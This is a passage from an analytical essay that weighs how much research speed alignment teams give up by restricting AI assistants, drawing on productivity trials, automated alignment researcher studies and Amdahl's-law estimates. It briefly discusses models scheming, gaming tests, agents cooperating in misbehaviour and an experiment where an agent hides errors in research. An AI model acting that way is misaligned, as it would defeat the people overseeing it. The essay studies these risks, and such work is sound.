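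| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A negative figure means that tasks took less time, so METR's "speedup of -18%" is an improvement, though the phrase is easy to misread as a slowdown. An 18% cut in time lets a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours.

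Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so these figures are consistent with AI making no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, because METR itself considered the data too unreliable to support that claim.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

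A trial can understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the measured time saving would be 10%. Over all ten, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, making her about three times as fast.

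METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people who would have agreed to work without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Agents also made timing harder, because a developer may do something unrelated while an agent works and then has to guess how much time the task took.

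It's hard to say how large the bias was. METR says that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers were probably the heaviest AI users. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the data. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. If AI was doubling anyone's speed in late 2025, it was mostly on work outside the trial.

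METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the conclusion depends more on what developers told METR than on the measurements. A refusal to work without AI shows that people value the tools, but not that the tools make them faster, since the developers in the first trial also thought well of AI while it was slowing them down.

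### Faster work and more valuable work

AI has saved the developer in the example 40 hours on the two long tasks only if she would have spent that time on them without it. Otherwise, it has let her do extra work, which may or may not be worth much.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Most were software engineers, researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

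METR illustrates the gap with someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by speed, that person's gain is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

even if hardly anyone needed the website. An alignment team could easily make the same mistake with plots and dashboards, so value is the better guide to how much an assistant would advance its research.

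The respondents thought their gain in value had grown from a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 a year later, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are quite that large. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have given it too much weight. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

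On the other hand, the answers were fairly consistent with one another, and METR discarded only 3% of them. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands, so they were describing more capable tools than those in the first trial.

The main unknown is how much people overestimate their speedup. Developers in the 2025 trial estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If people still overestimated by that much, a reported gain of 2 would be about 1.3. But when METR published its survey, it knew of no other study that had collected both estimated and measured speedups from the same people, and one result from 16 developers is not enough to correct later surveys.

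Companies' surveys of their own staff provide even weaker evidence. METR notes that the surveys in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that a later one polled 130 people on Slack. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

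### What scientists report

Scientists in other fields report smaller savings than the programmers do. For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google, MIT and elsewhere surveyed 637 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. They said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Someone who did 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week would be working just under 1.2 times as fast.

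Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for checking, spending a quarter of them on it would leave a little over five.

The survey also found that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users. Both the savings and the backlogs might therefore be smaller among scientists in general.

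Some studies examine how scientists use AI rather than how much time it saves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests, more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

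This is probably the closest thing in everyday use to an oracle-style research assistant, and people clearly find plenty of uses for it. But the study didn't time anyone's work. Almost all survey respondents (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which shows only that they were optimistic.

Agents seem to be most popular where a whole experiment can run on a computer. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. According to *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions with Claude Code. The article also says that Claude raises computer science research output to 1.96 times its earlier level, a figure that comes from the Anthropic study's scenarios for how AI could speed up research rather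 than from a measurement.

### Agents in AI research

The newest experiment deals with AI research directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8×.

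This design avoids the worst problems of METR's second trial. Everyone does the same task, so participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI, and nobody has to work without it. The design counts only the hours that people actively work, which matters when an agent can carry on alone. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* had argued for something similar, with engineers repeating a fixed set of tasks whenever a new model came out. It estimated the cost at around $10,000 per model for 50 tasks of about an hour each.

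The pilot's speedup of 1.8 is relative to working with Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already saved its users some time, the speedup over working without AI would be higher, but the pilot can't show by how much. The pilot also used a single task with an unusually clear score. Even so, a gain of this size between two models within one year suggests that the 2025 trials are a poor guide to current tools.

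A non-randomised study of company records found a result in the same direction. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people rules out the possibility that better workers simply adopted the tools first. However, employees may have taken up new tools when they had more to do, or turned to work that is easier to count.

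Counting code is especially misleading. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge 8 times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers a gain of somewhat more than 2x. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. Experiments are closer to research than code is, but an agent can run many experiments that nobody learns much from.

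METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

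Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that would put AI's own contribution at 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed a little. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but said in the private version of the same report that it was plausible AI had. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

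The company-wide figure is less informative about restricted assistants than METR's pilot. It describes progress in capabilities at a company where agents do much of the work. By August 2026, they were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Requiring people to read and approve each result would further increase the demand on their attention.

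### How much of this applies to alignment research?

The programming results should carry over best to writing and running experiments. Alignment researchers have one advantage over the developers in METR's first trial, because code for a sycophancy experiment is often short and new. The slowdown in that trial seems to have come partly from working on large, old projects, where the developers had knowledge that no AI could match. The script in METR's 2026 pilot is much closer to what an alignment team might write, since researchers test many proposed fixes by fine-tuning a model.

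There is much less evidence for the other steps. None of these studies timed people designing a test for deception or judging whether a model was safe to release. Such work has no measure like running time to improve, and a researcher who finishes sooner may only have missed something. The first METR trial partly guarded against this by counting the time spent on changes that a reviewer requested before accepting the code. Review is a weaker safeguard for a safety assessment, because a reviewer can easily overlook a missing test.

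Which results apply also depends on the design. The studies of agents are the nearest match for an assistant trained under process supervision or without outcome-based reinforcement learning, although such an assistant would probably be less capable than the agents studied. Scientist AI and a hypothesis-only assistant would be used more like chatbots, and the evidence on chatbots is mostly about how often people use them and what for. The Copilot trial did time people using a tool that couldn't act by itself, but it tested only one small programming task, with a model that is now several generations old.

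No study described here compares the same model with and without the ability to act. Developers in METR's trials could choose between chat and agents, and both groups in the 2026 pilot used AI as a partner on the same task. The improvement since early 2025 therefore reflects both better models and greater use of agents, and these figures don't show how much of it a team would lose by going back to chat alone.

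A laboratory could test this fairly cheaply by listing its upcoming experiments and tossing a coin for each to decide whether the team uses a given model as an agent or only to answer questions. Everyone would still have AI, so refusals should be less common than in METR's second trial. The laboratory would need to time the work until someone else had checked the result, and not just ask the researchers how long it took, because METR's 16 developers failed to notice a 19% slowdown on projects they had worked on for years.

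## How much research speed does each restriction give up?

How much research speed a restriction gives up depends on what a team could have done without it. For alignment research, the best evidence comes from two Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers, agents that test and improve their own ideas. Nobody has given a restricted assistant the same tasks, so estimates of the slowdown rely mostly on calculations based on how research time is spent.

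### Agents against human ideas

In the larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned a team of five agents to each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and shared a forum and a leaderboard, so each could see the others' code and scores. A team worked for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped improving, and usually tried 150 or more methods. The counts were 44 for reward hacking and 221 for sycophancy. The best method closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the reward hacking benchmarks, 82% on deception and only 26% on sycophancy.

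Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost at most about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that train the models.

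The comparison favored the agents. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so they were in effect doing the job of a hypothesis-only assistant. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per failure. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or was disqualified for doing too much damage to the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to outscore the researchers.

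Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. All these runs had access to the same kind of literature review, so the results show only that agents with such a review didn't need a person to choose the starting point.

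Every task also came with a ready measure of success, unlike the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Chen and colleagues have since dropped "reliably" from the paper's title and added "well-characterized", which describes the result better. Even these measures missed some side effects. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by up to 12 percentage points, and the check on general abilities could reliably detect only larger drops.

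The test on a stronger successor gives some idea of research speed on a more realistic task. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one harder problem, which was to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more intelligent than themselves. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

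In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing. The best method scored 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems found no significant improvement. Anthropic chose the problem because it suits automation unusually well, so 0.97 is close to a best case.

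Some of the preliminary results are more useful for judging restrictions than the headline score. Wen and colleagues found that agents made much less progress when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and committing to them used up computing that the agents would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow. Without one, they first ran a small experiment to check an idea's premise. These findings come from development logs, not controlled trials, but they suggest that separating ideas from experiments slows research by more than the time spent passing messages between the two.

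By contrast, giving each of the nine agents a different vague direction helped a lot, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas. A person can write nine such directions in an afternoon, so leaving this task to people gives up almost no research speed.

### The speed of a whole project

To estimate what a restriction costs, it helps to divide a project into steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides AI research in much the same way as the six steps of the sycophancy project, and notes that automation can range from a hypothesis generator to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. If the steps follow one another, then

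project speedup = 1 / Σ (a step's share of the time / the speedup on that step)

where the sum runs over all the steps and the shares are those of a project without AI. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer has limited benefits. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in hardware design, works through a simple case. If generating a design takes 20% of the time and AI makes that 20 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even an infinitely fast generator would give just 1.25.

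Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days without AI, divided as in the first column of figures below. The shares and speedups are invented. In the second column, an assistant that only answers questions makes people 5 times faster at proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. In the third, it also makes them 5 times faster at coding. In the fourth, agents do everything except the final judgement, 20 times faster than people. The last column is the same as the fourth, except that experiments take as long as they would without AI.

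| Days spent on each step | No AI | Answers only | Answers and code | Agents | Agents, fixed running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Design | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code | 30 | 30 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Analysis | 20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Judgement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 44 | 14.5 | 33.5 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

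Limiting the assistant to answering questions makes the project take 4.7 times as long as it would with agents, but only about twice as long if the experiments' running time can't shrink. How much the restriction slows the project therefore depends heavily on what causes the delays. Agents can remove delays that come from people, such as a finished run that nobody looks at until Monday, but they can speed up training on the same chip only by finding a more efficient way to train the model.

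The last column is probably closer to most experimental work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that when agents did whole research projects, experiments took 67–83% of the total time. In the invented project, running experiments takes 60% of the time once agents do most of the rest. Buying more computing power may not solve this. One of the agents in the same study didn't produce better papers when it ran on more powerful chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit it.

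The nearest available figures for how alignment researchers spend their time come from computer systems research. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 31 PhD students in that field, who spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. If AI did both instantly, the students would work only 1.7 times as fast, because they would still have to define the problem, build the test environment and write the paper.

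The speedups in the table are also generous, since a factor of 5 is larger than the speedup in any of the randomised trials of programmers. If an assistant that only answers questions made people twice as fast at those three steps, the whole project would be just 1.25 times as fast.

### Why parallel work raises output further

The formula gives the time one project takes from start to finish, but a team can run several at once. If experiments in the example need no attention while they run, a researcher without AI spends 80 days of her own time on each project. An assistant that only answers questions reduces this to 48 days, and one that also helps with code reduces it to 24. If agents do everything except the judgement, she spends 10 days.

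She can start the next project while the experiments for the last one run. With enough chips and agents, her output over a year would therefore be 80/48 ≈ 1.7 times as high with answers alone, 3.3 times with code as well, and 8 times with agents. Because experiments can overlap, agents could let her finish 8 times as many projects even if each experiment takes as long as before and a single project gets only 3 times faster.

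In a 1988 paper on Amdahl's law, John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. His paper is cited by *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of human effort in AI-assisted work. *Between Spark and Silicon* cautions, however, that speeding up a step saves no time if its output would only wait for a review.

Agents can also work on the same problem in parallel. A hypothesis-only restriction would slow this work the most, because people would have to build every attempt. If coding and starting each of 150 methods took a person only four hours, the total would be 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, compared with two days for the agents.

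But the team might not need all 150 methods. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two of the failures by benchmark score, then tested four from each ranking in a separate audit. For deception, a middle-ranked method did as well as the top-ranked one. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads, a middle-ranked method improved the untrained model's audit score by 6.2 points, and the top-ranked method improved it by only 0.4 points more. People who tried a few dozen of an assistant's suggestions might therefore get most of the benefit. But this evidence is limited, and the middle-ranked methods had also benefited from what the agents learned from earlier ones.

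### What each design gives up

The speedups in the table below use the same invented shares as before. Agents without these restrictions would reach a speedup of 3.0 if running time can't shrink and 6.9 if it can.

| Design | What it leaves to people | Likely loss of speed | Measured or estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only assistant | Code, running, analysis and judgement, as well as the choice of experiments | Large: a speedup of about 1.2 | Estimated |
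| Scientist AI, used to answer questions | Code, running and judgement | Large: about 1.5 | Estimated, as nobody has a full version to time |
| Assistant without outcome-based reinforcement learning | Judgement, and more checking and repair of code | Moderate: about 2.3 with fixed running time, if its help falls from 20 times to 5 | Estimated |
| Assistant under process supervision | Judgement, and approval of steps during training | Small if overseers recognise good steps, otherwise unknown | Not measured on real research |
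| Ordinary agents without internet access | Judgement | None detected, given a literature review prepared in advance | Measured, but with one run per condition |

The biggest difference is between designs that let the AI write and run code and designs that don't. If running time is fixed, an agent that speeds up the other steps by 10 times gives an overall speedup of 2.7, compared with 3.0 for one that speeds them up by 20 times. Process supervision could therefore make an assistant considerably slower without slowing the project much. But the formula applies only if the assistant finishes its steps. An assistant without outcome-based reinforcement learning may often get stuck partway through an experiment and hand it back to a person. Its real speedup could then be much closer to that of an assistant that only answers questions.

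Scientist AI's designers would like it to help with judgement too. If it made people twice as fast at that step, the overall speedup would rise from 1.5 to about 1.6. The code and the experiments limit the gain because they take half of the original time. Kwa describes the reverse problem at AI companies, where faster coding can raise total output only by a limited amount if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck.

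In their work on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed one part of the agents' setup at a time, including internet access. In the first 150 methods, a team with the full setup closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score. A team without internet access closed 29.4% if it had a literature review prepared beforehand and 20.7% if it didn't. A team without the shared forum closed 17.1%. Repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these results did, so even the order is uncertain. There is no sign that cutting off the internet slowed the agents, which is encouraging for limits like OpenAI's stored copy of the web. Preventing agents from reading one another's results seems to slow research more, though it could make it harder for them to cooperate in misbehaviour.

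### Where a restriction costs little

A restriction on writing and running code slows research least when the project needs little code. Literature reviews are the clearest case, since an assistant that can't act can still summarise the papers someone gives it. Theory is similar. Suppose a theoretical project is 50% reading and proposing ideas, 30% working through arguments and 20% judging the result. An assistant that makes people 5 times faster at the first two parts speeds up the whole project 2.8 times, and agents that do those parts 20 times faster speed it up 4.2 times. The restricted project therefore takes 1.5 times as long as the one with agents, compared with 4.7 times in the experimental example. The gap disappears if the same model can reason as well in a single answer as it can as an agent.

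Leaving people to decide what to measure may even improve the research. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks to test other AI research agents. A benchmark is more informative if it is difficult without being broken. When the agent worked alone, it built a benchmark that was too easy to measure much, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When the agent had detailed human instructions and a selected set of sources, Claude scored 65.9 and 84.4 on two other benchmarks. A single sentence of direction helped less, giving scores of 83.1 and 90.7. Li and colleagues made only one fully autonomous run and expect the need for people to change as models improve. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human ideas, but this is compatible with Li and colleagues' results because Chen's agents already had good benchmarks, chosen by people, to work towards.

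The choice of measure matters for speed as well as safety, because fast progress on a bad measure is wasted. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

As in biology, a restriction gives up less speed when experiments are very slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, a delay that benchmarks of research skill leave out. Chen and colleagues expect the same for harder alignment failures, some of which may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Suppose running experiments takes 80% of a project's time and can't be sped up, while coding takes 7%, judgement 5% and the other three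 steps 8% together. Agents would then speed up the project by a factor of 1.17 and an assistant that only answers questions by 1.07, so the restriction would add less than a tenth to the time the project takes with agents. A team with plenty of spare chips would lose more, because agents could run many of these long experiments at once.

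## Can restricted safety research keep pace with automated capabilities research?

The main practical argument against restricted assistants is that safety research would fall behind capabilities research, which AI companies are also automating. If agents speed up capabilities research while alignment researchers still write their own code and run their own experiments, less safety research will be finished before each new model arrives. A restriction that doubled the length of alignment projects would matter less if new models arrived at a steady rate.

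### How far companies have automated AI research

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that agents now take on complex tasks and speed up experiments across the company's research teams. OpenAI defined "intern" itself and judged its own success, but meeting the first target on time makes the second more believable.

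METR estimated in October that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. People still direct the research at both companies.

Some of their leaders expect that to change soon. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that there will be a fully automated system of many research agents by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both work for companies that benefit when investors believe such forecasts. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen.

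### How a difference in speed adds up

Capabilities research could keep accelerating, because better models make better researchers. In Lermen's simple model, research ability C grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

The model gives exponential growth, assuming that agents can overcome slow experiments, limited chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Lermen acknowledges that others doubt this assumption.

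The gap can become large even with those limits in place. In the invented 100-day alignment project, an assistant that only answers questions helps with steps that take 40 days. Even if those steps took no time, 60 days would remain, so the project could go at most 1.67 times as fast. With agents, the 20 days of running experiments and 10 days of human judgement would remain, so the project could go up to 3.3 times as fast. A capabilities project with the same structure could go up to 5 times as fast, because a benchmark can replace most of the judgement.

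Suppose research approaches these limits over two years. The speeds below are invented, and 1 is the speed without AI.

| | Capabilities research with agents | Safety research with agents | Safety research with answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Months 7–12 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Months 13–18 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Months 19–24 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Months of ordinary progress after two years | 81 | 63 | 36 |

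Safety research falls 18 months behind even with agents. With answers only, it falls 45 months behind.

If making the next models safe takes 36 months of ordinary research, a team with agents would finish in 15 months, by which time capabilities would have advanced by 42 months' worth of ordinary progress. The restricted team would need the full two years, and capabilities would have advanced by 81 months' worth by then, so its methods would have to work on much stronger models.

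The result depends heavily on how much capabilities research accelerates. If it stayed at twice its old speed, it would make 48 months of progress in two years, and the restricted team would be only 12 months behind. But the table leaves out the extra projects that agents could run in parallel.

### The case for automating safety research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly in very little time. He is most afraid that fast AI labour will improve capabilities while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". He thinks people would then run out of time unless safety needs only a little human labour or developers hold capabilities back.

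He suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP, which would then help them finish much sooner.

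Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP by its thinking, so an oracle might qualify. But people would still have to run the experiments, and he wants to keep them from delaying the research. He suggests that people could evaluate automated research while it continues and step in only when they find a problem.

Automation might favour capabilities research even if nobody restricted safety research. Lermen points out that capabilities researchers have clear scores to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment has few measures like this, and some of its questions are conceptual, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. Restrictions would therefore widen a gap that would probably exist anyway.

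Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the difficulty of evaluating some work also slows the automation of capabilities research and other sciences. This gives companies commercial reasons to get better at evaluation, though he worries that they may do so too late to help with alignment.

Carlsmith's essay doesn't show that automation would succeed. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to learn from. A company might also neglect the tedious work of adapting AI to alignment research, or give the finished system too little computing power. Carlsmith considers these problems extremely serious and thinks restraining capabilities would be very important even with automated alignment research.

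### Could Scientist AI arrive in time?

In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio, Wiblin mentions critics who think Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars, a little over US$200 million. It had previously raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. LawZero will use the new money to open a Berlin office and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

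Scientist AI would still need far more than this to match the leading models. Training a version that large would cost billions of dollars, and the two governments' entire commitment would cover only a small part of that. The leading companies could afford to try, Bengio told Wiblin.

The schedule is tight too. LawZero's first demonstrations are due in 2027, and Be Giant reports that Scientist AI will start as a guardrail. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028, but LawZero has given no date for a Scientist AI that could do alignment research at a similar level.

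Bengio replies that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if nobody can guarantee that this one will be ready. He told Wiblin that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Wiblin suggested that a company that had fallen behind might bet on Scientist AI to leap ahead, and Bengio found this plausible. Such a company could supply the missing billions, but none has announced such a plan.

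This is a good reason to fund Scientist AI, but it leaves open what alignment researchers should use until that system is ready. Any laboratory could immediately adopt other restrictions, such as taking away a current model's tools or asking it only for hypotheses. These restrictions slow research, but there is no risk that they will arrive too late.

### Research that is fast but wrong

Faster safety research helps only if people can rely on it. When Bowkis and colleagues warn of convincing but wrong safety assessments, their main concern is what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. (Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can reliably say whether a picture contains one.)

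Scientists have often recovered from poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake in time, because the first clear sign of it could be harm from a model they had declared safe.

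One of these hard tasks is deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about stronger models. Another is combining many results into a single estimate of risk. Even when every result is sound, the estimate can be far too confident if the results share a hidden weakness.

Suppose ten studies look for signs that a new model is scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss is

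0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten would fail if it were. The chance of missing the scheming is then at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Running 100 studies based on the same theory wouldn't bring it below 5%.

Automation could make such errors more common. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they may make the same mistake. Some of their mistakes may also differ from human ones, which makes them harder for reviewers to spot. There could also be too much work to review. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read working full-time. Much of this would not need reading, but people would have to rely on other AI systems to identify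 the parts that did.

### Would restricted assistants make fewer of these errors?

Making people do more of the work should help with the volume. A team using a hypothesis-only assistant would produce fewer studies and understand them better, because its members had run them. But if all the hypotheses came from one model, the studies could still share a blind spot. People also share biases, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors in human research too.

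Process supervision could make convincing mistakes more likely because it rewards an assistant for work its overseers approve of. An assistant trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning would have less practice at gaming tests, but it could still copy the mistakes in its training examples. Learning from experts' ratings would also reward it for work that looks right to them.

Scientist AI has the best chance of avoiding these problems, at least in principle. Its training doesn't reward it for winning approval, and a correct posterior would account for shared assumptions. A researcher could ask for the probability that a model is scheming given all ten studies, instead of multiplying ten separate estimates. The system should give little extra weight to a tenth study that relies on the same theory as the other nine. But one network would produce every estimate, so its errors could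 affect all of them, and the safety theorem doesn't cover unintentional errors.

Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to find ways to train agents that perform these tasks reliably, and do not propose restricting assistants. For example, researchers could train agents to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that the agents will also learn to predict scheming. This resembles what a Predictor would do and has the same weakness, because success at predicting the results of today's tests reveals little about scheming if the tests are poor.

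They also suggest an experiment comparing restricted and unrestricted assistants. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Repeating this with different kinds of assistant would show whether slower, restricted research gives people a better chance of noticing mistakes.

### Relying on models that nobody can vouch for

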